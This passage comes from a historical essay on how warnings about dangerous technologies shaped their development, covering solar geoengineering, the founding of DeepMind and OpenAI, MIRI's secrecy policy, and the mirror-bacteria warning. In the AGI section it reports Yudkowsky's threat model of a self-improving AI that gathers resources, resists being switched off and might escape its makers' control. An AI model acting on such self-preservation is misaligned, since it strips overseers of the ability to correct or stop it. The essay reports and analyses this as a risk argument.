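Möller is more sceptical of the influence of Crutzen's essay. She cites the historian James Fleming, who found that interest was already rising in 2003 and 2004, when the US National Research Council, the Defense Department and Britain's Tyndall Centre were organising workshops and reports. NASA's Ames centre co-sponsored a conference on managing solar radiation in 2006. She thinks this work probably mattered at least as much as his short essay, and that Crutzen became the figurehead because his standing made the growing interest easy to justify.

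Her evidence suggests that the research would have grown without Crutzen. But official interest was not enough alone, since few scientists took up the subject after the National Academy of Sciences gave it considerable prestige in 1992. Most likely, worsening emissions created demand for the research, and Crutzen made it safe for younger researchers to do it, perhaps several years sooner than they otherwise would have.

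### Does talking about it weaken support for emissions cuts?

Economists use the term "moral hazard" for the tendency of insured people to take more risks. Opponents of geoengineering research borrowed it for the fear that people who hear of a possible remedy will care less about emissions. Researchers have tested this on members of the public and mostly found the opposite.

In 2016 the economist Christine Merk and two colleagues published an experiment with more than 650 people in Germany. They told some participants about stratospheric aerosol injection, then offered everyone the chance to buy carbon offsets with real money. Those who had been told about the method spent more, apparently because it alarmed them. A year earlier, a team led by the law professor Dan Kahan had reported a study of 3,000 people, half in the United States and half in England. Participants who first read about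 geoengineering were less politically divided than the others over the evidence for climate change, and no less concerned about it.

Adam Corner and Nick Pidgeon found a possible exception in a 2014 experiment with about 600 people in Britain. Each participant read an argument that geoengineering would undermine efforts to cut emissions or an argument that it would not. Overall, participants found the first argument more convincing. But those who already doubted climate change were more likely to say that the prospect of geoengineering would reduce their own motivation to act. Participants in an earlier public consultation by Britain's Natural Environment Research Council saw geoengineering and emissions cuts as complementary, according to Josh Horton's *NERC Geoengineering dialogue report published today*.

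These results are good evidence against the idea that ordinary people will relax about climate change as soon as they hear about putting sulphur in the stratosphere. They are much weaker evidence about oil companies or finance ministers, the groups that worried officials in 2001. An experiment also measures the response to one short text, and years of campaigning might have a different effect. Wagner and Merk (2019), in *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, accept that the technology crowds out some emissions cuts and that vested interests will exploit it. They still see no reason to avoid research, and ask whether "the greater moral problem is not talking" about it.

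Emissions data can't settle whether discussing solar geoengineering openly weakened the pressure on governments to cut emissions. Carbon dioxide emissions were more than 25 percent higher in 2025 than in 2006, but they had also risen throughout the decades when scientists kept quiet, so if silence was meant to keep up that pressure, it did not achieve much.

### Experiments that never flew

Computer modelling became respectable after 2006, but outdoor tests did not. In 2011 a British project called SPICE planned to spray water from a hose held up by a balloon, a kilometre above a disused Norfolk airfield. The water could not have affected the climate. Campaign groups objected that the test was a first step towards deployment, and the funders postponed it. In May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, cancelled it. He cited the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application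 on the delivery system by two people connected with the project. The patent application was a legitimate concern that had little to do with stigma.

The Harvard experiment SCoPEx is a clearer case. Keith and the chemist Frank Keutsch wanted to release a kilogram or two of mineral dust from a balloon and measure how it behaved. Their first flight, planned for Sweden in June 2021, would have tested only the equipment and released nothing. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups asked them to stop, partly because nobody had consulted them. Harvard's advisory committee recommended a delay, and in March 2024 the university ended the project without a flight. Issues in Science and Technology's *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard* called the experiment "innocuous" and argued that opponents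 of such research were increasing the risks. But the opponents worried less about the dust than about the flight normalizing solar geoengineering.

In January 2022 the political scientist Frank Biermann and dozens of other scholars called for an international non-use agreement, under which governments would promise not to fund the technology's development, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents or deploy it. Hundreds of researchers signed the call. Supporters of a ban could already point to a 2010 decision by the 193 parties to the UN biodiversity convention, which C2G's *Governance for a Ban on Geoengineering* describes as a de facto moratorium. Biermann's group argued that the technology could not be governed fairly in the world as it is. Scientists can answer that argument on its substance, but the signatures also formed a public list of colleagues who thought the work should lose its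 funding, which a young researcher choosing a subject would probably notice.

According to thinc.blog's *geoengineering back on the table* (2023), more than 60 other scientists responded with their own public letter in early 2023, calling for more research and for field experiments. The signers included James Hansen, one of the first to warn about global warming.

### Money arrives

Public and private funders have since entered the field. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds risky research, is spending £56.8 million on its Exploring Climate Cooling programme, which includes small outdoor experiments. Stardust, a start-up founded by Israeli physicists, is developing its own reflective particles. It has raised $75 million in total, including $60 million in October 2025. Young (2026) reported in September, in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop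 sunlight-reflecting particles*, that the company wants governments as customers.

In October 2026 more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for three days to discuss intervening in the climate. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a field that is becoming more public but remains divided over money, governance and deployment. Much of the opposition has moved from universities to legislatures. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) reports that many American states considered bills between 2024 and 2026 to ban or strictly regulate outdoor research and deployment.

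In *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, Dakota Gruener (2026) complained that six decades after the first papers on solar geoengineering, nobody can say whether the world could ever use it responsibly. She published a list of 45 research activities that might provide an answer.

### Who builds when cautious scientists stay away?

Supporters of research often argue that if careful scientists avoid a subject, careless people will take it over. The order of events fits this argument. Harvard's SCoPEx, which had an advisory committee, was stalled in 2022 and never flew. That year, a two-person American company called Make Sunsets, which had no such committee, released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking permission and began selling "cooling credits" to the public.

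But the company's balloons carried far too little sulphur to change the climate, and in December 2026 it had 13 months of cash left, according to *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026). *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) found that cooling the planet by 1°C by the middle of the century would take a fleet of a hundred or more specialised aircraft, which only ten states could manage. Of those, it concluded, only the United States and China could go ahead alone against the opposition of other countries. A reckless start-up therefore could not take control of the climate, whether or not researchers stayed silent.

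Stardust could sell its technology to a government able to deploy it. The company's investors might have backed it even if SCoPEx had flown, so there is little reason to blame the experiment's cancellation for the company's existence. But the cancellation left officials with fewer independent measurements for checking a supplier's claims. In *Planetary Power*, Olivia Lazard (2026) warns that states and companies increasingly pursue the technology for strategic advantage while governance lags behind. Under those conditions, a buyer may be in a hurry, and its rivals may be unable to judge what it has bought.

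ARIA has funded three two-day crisis simulations of this problem, in which 35 academics, policy experts and campaigners played governments and other parties negotiating over stratospheric aerosol injection. ARIA's *Who decides?* (November 2026) reports that none of the groups could agree on a framework. The players often overlooked the scientists in the room, and countries that could not produce or check evidence for themselves could not take part on equal terms. These failures support Biermann's doubts about governance as much as they support ARIA's case for more research. They also suggest that evidence from cautious scientists would be useful only if governments were willing to consider it.

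## Artificial general intelligence, 2000 to today

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do practically any intellectual task a person can, and superintelligence means one that greatly surpasses people. The people who first warned about superintelligence had almost no standing, unlike Paul Crutzen, who was already famous when he made geoengineering respectable. In trying to prevent a catastrophe, they helped inspire and finance two of the firms that now lead the race to build AGI.

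### A disreputable idea

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught 20-year-old American writer, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to speed up the development of AI. He soon began to worry that a superintelligent machine might be disastrous, and from 2005 the institute worked mainly on that danger. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Yudkowsky argued that a machine able to do AI research could improve its own design, and that the improved machine could do the same again, faster. It might soon be far more capable than any human. Unless its makers had given it exactly the right goals, it would have reasons to gather resources and to resist attempts to switch it off. People who believed this warning also had to believe that such a machine was possible and would be extraordinarily powerful. They would therefore raise their estimates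 of both *p*, the chance of success, and *V*, the value of succeeding, in the builder's calculation *pV* > *C*.

Few scientists took any of this seriously in the 2000s. Funders had cut back on AI twice, in the 1970s and around 1990, after researchers promised too much. Most of those who stayed in the field preferred to talk about narrow problems such as recognising speech. Shane Legg was an exception. In 2011 he put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 50 per cent. He told TIME in 2023 that he had reached this estimate more than twenty years earlier, when he was a software engineer and read *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which extrapolated the growth of computing power. After reading the book, Legg wrote a doctoral thesis called "Machine Super Intelligence", which won a prize from the Canadian affiliate of Yudkowsky's institute.

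Legg said that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who later shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, both "thought I was pretty crazy having that prediction". Their doubts seem to have been sincere. In The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of Nick Bostrom, Hinton tells Bostrom that he expects human-level AI no sooner than 2070. He also says he fears that governments will use it to terrorise people, and when Bostrom asks why he does the research, he admits that the prospect of discovery is "too sweet". If Hinton had been trying to hide that AI was feasible, he would hardly have said this to a philosopher in front of a reporter. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio both said they had changed their minds and now expected human-level AI within five to twenty years.

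### DeepMind finds an investor

In 2006 Yudkowsky's institute began holding the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI and its dangers, at first with Stanford University and with money from Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. In 2009, at University College London, Legg met Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy and computer game designer. In 2010 they founded DeepMind with Hassabis's childhood friend Mustafa Suleyman, aiming to build AGI and use it to solve humanity's other problems.

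They needed an investor who didn't find this ridiculous. Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the 2010 summit and reached Thiel through it. Hassabis has recalled that he started by talking to Thiel about chess and came away with a second meeting. Thiel became DeepMind's first major backer, and Alton, in *The end is nigh*, credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce them. Jaan Tallinn, who later helped to plan the Cambridge centre on existential risk, invested in two later rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

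Legg got his ambition from Kurzweil, and DeepMind's other founders didn't get theirs from Yudkowsky either. But people who warned about AGI and people who hoped to build it were both looking for rich people who already thought it possible. Such people were rare, and the summit brought them together. This connection mattered more because the stigma around AGI left DeepMind with few other places to ask for funding.

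Legg also used the stigma when hiring. He talked to applicants about how soon AGI might come and what it might do, because "a lot of people found that sort of thing completely bonkers" and he wanted to see how they reacted. The firm therefore filled with people who believed the feasibility claim, had heard the warning, and chose to join anyway.

### *Superintelligence* and OpenAI

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. That summer Bostrom, who had coined the term "attention hazard" three years earlier, published *Superintelligence*. The book argued that AI might be more dangerous than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons, and it became a New York Times best-seller. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. A commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman)* says that Musk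 and Sam Altman both read the book and both met Bostrom in 2015.

In February 2015, when Altman ran Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". *Linkpost Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence* reproduces this post and its sequel. Altman had planned to write only the sequel, on what to do about the threat, but people who read his drafts convinced him that he first had to explain why anyone should be afraid. His main proposal was government regulation.

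Three months later, on 25 May, Altman emailed Musk with another plan. He had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and his answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he would rather see "someone other than Google" get there first. The message opens *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of correspondence made public through Musk's later lawsuit. Its founders announced OpenAI that December.

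The founders were particularly afraid of Hassabis. In a 2016 email quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In an email to Musk the next year, a co-founder mentioned Musk's concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". In Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, says that Hassabis had meant to reach AGI first and use Google's lead to make it safe, and that OpenAI's founders spoiled the plan because they didn't trust him with so much power. Kokotajlo was not there in 2015, but the emails support his account.

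AGI was still disreputable enough to make recruiting hard. Altman described the pursuit of AGI as "cancelable". "People were afraid to talk to me," he recalled in an interview quoted in *Sam Altman says he ‘stalked’ his OpenAI cofounder* (Dyos, 2025). He followed Ilya Sutskever, a leading neural network researcher, around a conference until he caught him in a hallway. Sutskever became OpenAI's chief scientist.

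The warnings attracted far more money for building AI than for studying its dangers. In August 2015 MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), and Musk had given $10 million for research on the dangers. Four months later OpenAI's backers announced $1 billion in pledges. OpenAI received much less than that in its early years, but still far more than the budgets of the institutes whose arguments had helped inspire it.

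In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, because he had interested many people in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone respectable would discuss the subject, and had been "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky was by then one of OpenAI's harshest critics, so Altman may have enjoyed crediting him. The comparison also gives Yudkowsky too much credit, since Hinton and Sutskever had done the research that made AGI look achievable. But Altman was in a position to know why he started OpenAI, and the order of events in 2014 and 2015 fits what he wrote.

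### Would the same firms have appeared anyway?

In 2012 Sutskever, Hinton and Alex Krizhevsky entered a contest for programs that identify objects in photographs. Their program was a neural network with many layers, a method known as deep learning, trained on two graphics cards made for video games. It got about 15 per cent of the images wrong, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. The next year Google hired all three and Facebook opened its own AI laboratory. Both companies could see that neural networks were valuable without Yudkowsky telling them. Cheap computing had made the method work, and large firms would have gone on investing in it regardless of what anyone wrote about superintelligence.

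DeepMind, however, was two years old by then, so the contest can't explain how it began. Without the summit, Hassabis and Legg might have failed to raise money in 2010, but after 2012 they would probably have found it elsewhere. If so, Thiel's investment gained them two or three years. A delay of that length might still have mattered, because Google might not have been able to buy DeepMind in 2014, and Altman and Musk would have lacked the rival that alarmed them.

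OpenAI is harder to imagine without the warnings. Its founders said they were starting it because AGI was coming and the wrong people might control it, and neither idea came from the photograph contest. Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote that he hoped to "shift the dialog towards being about humanity winning". Sutskever would certainly have done important research wherever he worked, and in 2017 Google researchers published the design behind today's language models. But OpenAI bet earlier and more heavily than its rivals on training ever larger versions of that design.

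People who think AGI is feasible will pay more for it and so can get it sooner, even when the price of computing falls on its own. Suppose that the price halves every two years and that training some system costs $100 million today. In four years it will cost $25 million, so a firm willing to spend $100 million can have the system four years before a firm that will spend only $25 million. This gain is limited because getting the system another two years earlier doubles the cost.

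Some of Yudkowsky's readers accept that he had this influence and think it did good. They had expected AGI to come from finance or large technology companies that gave no thought to the danger, and they prefer founders who had at least read Bostrom. This argument is fair for DeepMind, whose founders were going to try anyway, but less convincing for OpenAI, which began competing with what had been the only leading project.

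The warnings probably changed who was building AGI and brought the work forward by a few years, but there is little reason to think they determined whether anyone would build it. This is the clearest case so far of warnings drawing in capable builders, because the builders said so and their private emails support this. Zawahiri also said that his enemy's warnings had drawn him in, but his programme failed.

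### A spectator or a participant

Musk left OpenAI in February 2018 after the other founders refused to let him take control of it. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that asked all laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. He had registered a new AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter came out.

He gave his reasons that July in an online talk, reported by Hagy (2023) in *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing*. He said it looked as though AGI was going to happen, so one could "either be a spectator or a participant", and a spectator "can't do much to influence the outcome". He added that he didn't want a single company to dominate AI.

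This argument depends on the premise that AGI is coming regardless. If it is, refusing to build won't prevent it, and what matters is whether one more builder makes the outcome better or worse. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20 per cent if Musk watches and 18 per cent if he builds something safer than his rivals do. He should then take part. But a new competitor also makes the others hurry, which Musk did not mention. If their haste adds three percentage points, the chance of a catastrophe rises to 21 per cent, and he should stay out.

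Nearly every founder in this history reasoned similarly and concluded that he would develop the technology more safely than his rivals. OpenAI's founders distrusted Hassabis. In 2021 a group that had come to distrust OpenAI left to start Anthropic. Musk started xAI, and in 2024 Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman the year before, left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion within three months. They can't all have been safer than the rest. But with five firms in the race, it matters less if one of them stops, so each new company also strengthened the premise behind this reasoning.

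### MIRI stops publishing

On 22 November 2018, MIRI announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Executive director Nate Soares wrote in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) that most results would stay inside the institute unless somebody decided to release them, usually because publication would make AI safer. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction yet to worries about openness in AI.

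MIRI was trying to work out how to build an AI system that reliably does what its makers intend. Soares thought people did not yet understand the problem well enough to state it precisely, and he called the search for better concepts "deconfusion". He could not tell in advance whether such concepts would help only with safety. He compared one possibility to interval arithmetic, which makes results more trustworthy by keeping track of rounding errors. It does not make computers faster, so publishing it is harmless. He compared the other possibility to probability theory. Nobody can sort photographs with probability theory alone, but researchers relied on it when they invented the programs that can. In that case, publishing MIRI's ideas might help people build AGI before anyone knew how to make it safe.

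Soares argued for long delays because such consequences might take five or ten years to appear. He also argued that secrecy helped the researchers. Some of them avoided new ideas that they hadn't yet checked for danger, and they reported thinking more freely in closed meetings where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Secrecy let them postpone the check until an idea was about to leave the institute. It also spared them from explaining unfinished ideas to outsiders, who seldom found such ideas useful. He compared MIRI's output to Michael Faraday's notebooks on electricity, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced the subject to a few equations.

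MIRI's policy was mostly about methods. Its view that superintelligence was feasible was already public, because Yudkowsky had been writing so for well over a decade. But some people in his circle also wanted silence about forecasts. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, wrote in 2021 that she had considered publishing an estimate of when AI would arrive, and that others discouraged her because open discussion might make it arrive sooner. That was strategic silence in the full sense, and it looks futile, because Legg had published his own estimate in 2011 and was running an AI laboratory.

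Reactions to the 2018 policy were mixed. One reader, in *On MIRI's new research directions*, thought it sensible simply because it would help people concentrate. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios it was useful for one organisation to try this, "if only so that it generates data" about the consequences. Soares conceded that MIRI would find it harder to work with outsiders who cared about the same problems. Donors and fellow scientists also had no good way to judge the quality of the hidden work.

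At the end of 2020, MIRI reported that the research it had begun in 2017, which its secrecy policy was largely meant to protect, had mostly failed. One of its researchers later wrote that some work should still be secret, but that his time there had left him feeling burned out on doing secret work. Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since the problem was very hard and researchers who published their work did not solve it either. But it kept outsiders from pointing out mistakes or taking over a promising line of work. The large advances in AI after 2018 came from training bigger neural networks, a method MIRI had not been working on. Its silence probably did little to slow the people building AI or to help those trying to guard against its dangers.

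MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that its top priority was now "broad public communication and policy change". The staff had grown more pessimistic that anyone would learn to make AI safe in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt its development. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This publicity conflicts less than it may seem to with MIRI's earlier request that its researchers keep their results to themselves, because MIRI had kept quiet about possible methods and was now publicising a danger. It had also come to believe that others would build superintelligence without its help.

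### When builders keep quiet

OpenAI's name suggested that it would share everything, which worried some of the people who feared AGI most. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), the blogger Scott Alexander returned to *The World Set Free*, the H. G. Wells novel that Szilard had read, and imagined a group of worried readers trying to stop any single country from monopolising atomic weapons. They invent a bomb that anyone can make at home and post instructions to every household. A small mistake in assembly usually causes an explosion that destroys half the world, and within a week both halves have been destroyed.

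The essay reached OpenAI's founders within weeks. Sutskever replied to its argument in a January 2016 email to Musk and the others, which OpenAI later published. He agreed that it would make sense to be less open as AGI came closer, and wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that openness was useful in the meantime, partly for recruitment. Altman had already told Musk, in a November 2015 email that OpenAI also published, that the planned bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

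OpenAI first exercised restraint in February 2019 with GPT-2, a program that wrote plausible English. It described and demonstrated what the program could do but withheld the largest versions, because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. After this partial disclosure, other researchers set about copying the model. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version to prove that withholding the original was futile. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a program designed to write fake news, and argued that defenders needed it for practice. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 that November.

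Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, noticed that both OpenAI and its critics had borrowed their arguments from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually warns the company that made it, waits a few weeks and then tells everyone. That works because the company can quickly write a fix and send it to its users over the internet, but nobody can send out a fix for readers who believe fake news. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that openness probably does less for security in AI than in software.

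Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected the common argument that researchers may as well publish because another group will soon publish the same research. Every researcher in a field can say this, and if they all act on it, they bring about the result they predicted. Musk's case for participating has the same weakness. Shevlane and Dafoe suggested that researchers instead ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field".

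GPT-2 did little documented harm, and critics still cite it as a false alarm. But when OpenAI released the far more capable GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing both safety and competition. Other leading firms now withhold similar details. In 1940, Breit had to persuade physicists to give up credit for their discoveries, but secrecy also protects AI companies' profits, so it has lasted without a committee to enforce it. The public still knows that the technology works, because the firms sell it.

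### Builders announce feasibility

The heads of the leading laboratories now make both the feasibility claim and the warning. In May 2023 Altman, Hassabis, Legg, Sutskever and Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In January 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" (preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note*, 2025). According to Digg, on 25 November 2026 Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, with a provisional estimate of 65 per cent. He uses the term for a system that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do.

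A forecast like Legg's contains a feasibility claim, because giving AGI a 65 per cent chance implies that it is possible. His claim is unusually credible because he has hardly changed the date he chose around 2000, even in years when it made him look foolish to the most eminent people in his field. Altman's claims need more caution, since OpenAI depends on investors who expect AGI, much as Ovchinnikov's laboratories depended on a Politburo that expected new weapons. A company head may sincerely believe a forecast and also have financial reasons to repeat it.

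The people building AI already say that AGI is feasible, and governments and rival companies have heard them. A cautious researcher who keeps quiet about feasibility therefore conceals almost nothing from any of these groups. There may still be a case for keeping a particular method secret, as MIRI tried to do. But a general silence would now mostly affect the public and any officials who still doubt that AGI is possible, who might use a warning to protect themselves.

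Some builders have become vague about the danger instead. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary on a public statement by Hassabis, complains of the statement's "don't say the thing" quality, because he doesn't name what might go wrong. Hassabis did acknowledge that experts disagree, but Soares, quoted there, was annoyed that he didn't say what they disagree about. In Soares's view, they disagree about whether the chance of total catastrophe is about 5 per cent or at least 50. Hassabis has signed a statement about extinction, so he is hardly concealing the danger. But someone who read only the later statement would learn that AGI is near and not how bad some experts think it could be.

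### Making superintelligence unacceptable

In the 2000s, scientists looked down on anyone who took AGI seriously, whether they wanted to build it or prevent it. Campaigners are now trying to stigmatize building superintelligence without stigmatizing the belief that it is possible. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The range of signatories made it hard to dismiss the idea as the concern of one political party or a small fringe group in California.

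Opponents answered that "superintelligence" is too vague a term for a law, and that scientists can hardly agree on whether a machine is safe before anyone has built it. Many also expect China to continue if the United States stops. The statement's supporters can reply that regulators routinely require drug companies to show that a product is safe before selling it. But drug companies can first test a medicine on a few volunteers, and there is no obvious equivalent for a machine that might escape its makers' control.

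In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI systems people already use. A ban on superintelligence alone may take effect too late, because by the sponsors' own argument such a machine would be hard to switch off. But if the law also bans the steps towards superintelligence, it will catch useful products, and the firms that sell them will fight it.

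That month Casar called a narrower measure a priority for the next Congress. It would ban recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better one. Yudkowsky had warned about this from the beginning. Recursive self-improvement is also hard to define. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman had called the help scientists were already getting from AI "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he acknowledged that it wasn't the same as a system rewriting its own code without people. The article also mentions researchers who were trying to build such a system. A law would have to specify how much of the work people must still do, and inspectors would have to check this inside the companies.

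The nanotechnology dispute suggests that stigma works best when influential people lose nothing by it. Chemists and officials could abandon Drexler's assemblers and keep their budgets, but AI companies would have to give up the goal that attracts their investors and many of their staff. These companies can also offer a talented graduate far more money and prestige than any campaigner can take away. Hassabis has proposed a milder alternative, a standards body that would evaluate whether AI models are dangerous. Soares objected that the proposal includes no plan for what to do when a model is dangerous.

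## Mirror bacteria, 2019 to today

Mirror bacteria are hypothetical microbes made entirely of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Some biologists who had hoped to create them gave up the goal, and in December 2024 they joined a public call for nobody to do so, although they thought success was at least ten years away. The heads of the leading AI companies, by contrast, kept building AI after signing a warning about it.

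### Left hands in right-handed gloves

Many molecules come in two versions that mirror each other like left and right hands, a property called chirality. The two versions contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but living things can react to them differently. In *The Doomsday Organism*, Zadeh gives the example of carvone, which smells of spearmint in one version and caraway in the other.

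All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. Louis Pasteur, who discovered molecular handedness in the 1840s, tried to reverse it in plants by growing them under a motor-driven mirror that made the sun appear to rise in the west, but this made no difference. Evolution could not reverse it either, according to *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), the paper that carried the warning. Evolution works in small steps, but the reversal would require flipping every molecule at once, which a laboratory might one day be able to do.

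A mirror bacterium should be able to live much as the original does, because it could feed on nutrients that have no handedness. But immune systems might miss it, because they detect invaders with sensors that fit the shapes of common bacterial molecules. James Smith, one of the paper's authors, told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that a mirror microbe would be like a left hand going into a right-handed glove. An undetected infection might grow until it killed the host. The viruses that attack bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many of the creatures that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. Even the mirror copy of a harmless species might therefore spread through soil and water like an invasive species, infecting plants and animals as well as people.

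### A cool project

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met for four days at a conference centre in Virginia to look for daring ideas that the US National Science Foundation should fund. They considered mirror bacteria a strong candidate. John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, said, "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool" (Ornes, 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). The participants thought the work might show how to design cells and how life began. They also hoped to use the microbes to make drugs from mirror molecules, which the body is slow to break down.

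Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, shared the foundation's first grant. Government funders in China and Germany also paid for research on mirror biology. Smith thinks people wanted to make mirror bacteria mainly because it would be "a really cool technical project". The New York Times (2024) reported that as late as 2023 the Australian chemist Richard Payne and his colleagues described mirror life as "one of the ultimate applications" of mirror proteins.

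Warnings had been in print for decades. In *Opening remarks* to a workshop, Smith (2025) quoted a 1992 letter to *Science* which said that mirror life would have "built-in immunity" to attack from ordinary life, and that anyone planning to synthesise life should think about this before starting. A 2010 article in *Wired* pointed out that mirror life would have no predators or diseases. According to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an essay by Jason Crawford, when the magazine asked the geneticist George Church about mirror pathogens, he at first replied that they couldn't infect us.

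Nobody at the 2019 meeting was hiding a danger or had denied one in bad faith. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, says his colleagues hadn't taken the early warnings seriously because mirror life seemed so far from anything chemists could make. The project was prestigious and had attracted people who could build the organism, but hardly anyone who could predict its effects. Glass recalls that there was no immunologist or infectious disease specialist in the room. He adds that chemists didn't know how much progress biologists had made on synthetic cells, and biologists didn't know how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become.

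### From a dinner to a working group

Kevin Esvelt, who had published the idea of CRISPR gene drives before testing it, handled mirror life differently. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, had been compiling files on biological catastrophes since about 2016, and somebody there suggested looking into mirror life. In 2019 the organisation began funding Esvelt's biosecurity research, including work on this question. He grew more worried as he read about immunity and predation.

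In February 2022 he described his concerns to Relman, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman couldn't, and consulted ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists he knew well. "Something about it was new to every person," he told Ornes. Relman later worked with the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak and a group that included Adamala to find an argument that mirror life would not be catastrophic.

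Through late 2023 and early 2024, the group asked specialists to refute the hypothesis. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, thought at first that there was no problem, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. "Who cares if it's a mirror?" he said. Then he realised that the immune response might fail earlier, when the body first has to detect an invader. Glass also thought at first that the danger couldn't be real. As he went through the arguments with Relman and a biologist from Open Philanthropy, he started "feeling ill", because his work over the previous 20 years might have helped make the catastrophe possible.

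Esvelt (2025) says in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* that all 43 people who wrote the *Science* paper or the longer report behind it began as sceptics. This is impressive, since several of them were arguing against their own research programme. But it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a specialist who heard the arguments and stayed unconvinced would have had no reason to sign.

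The group spent the second half of 2024 writing and warning people privately. Relman briefed the White House, defence officials and the National Security Agency. Others briefed the National Science Foundation, the United Nations, the British and Singaporean governments and Brazilian funders, and reached the Chinese government indirectly. Glass warned a committee of synthetic biologists a few weeks before publication, on condition that they kept the information to themselves. The group also gave at least one AI developer advance notice, so that it could check its model's answers on the subject.

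Almost three years passed between the dinner and the publication, and by the end dozens of scientists and several governments knew. Unlike Szilard's pact of 1939, the silence held, probably because there was little to gain by breaking it. The secret was mostly that a promising project had to stop. But the delay had a drawback, because scientists outside the group kept recommending the goal. Payne's article, for example, came out the year after Relman began to worry.

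### Why they told everyone

The group's full analysis, the 299-page *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria* (2024), opens by explaining why the group released it. The report acknowledges that drawing attention to a threat is not always the best way to reduce it, but argues that doing so was necessary here because the people most likely to build mirror bacteria were well-meaning scientists. Without a warning, it argues, ordinary research would probably lead to mirror bacteria within a few decades, and someone might make them hardier just to make them easier to grow.

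They also argued that a malicious group could not do the work alone. To succeed within a decade, it would need an effort like the Human Genome Project, with many skilled scientists, a large budget and free access to specialised suppliers. A public warning would stop scientists and funders from helping such a group by accident, while telling the group little that it could use in the near term. The warning was also meant to start a discussion of controls before advances in biology lowered the technical barriers.

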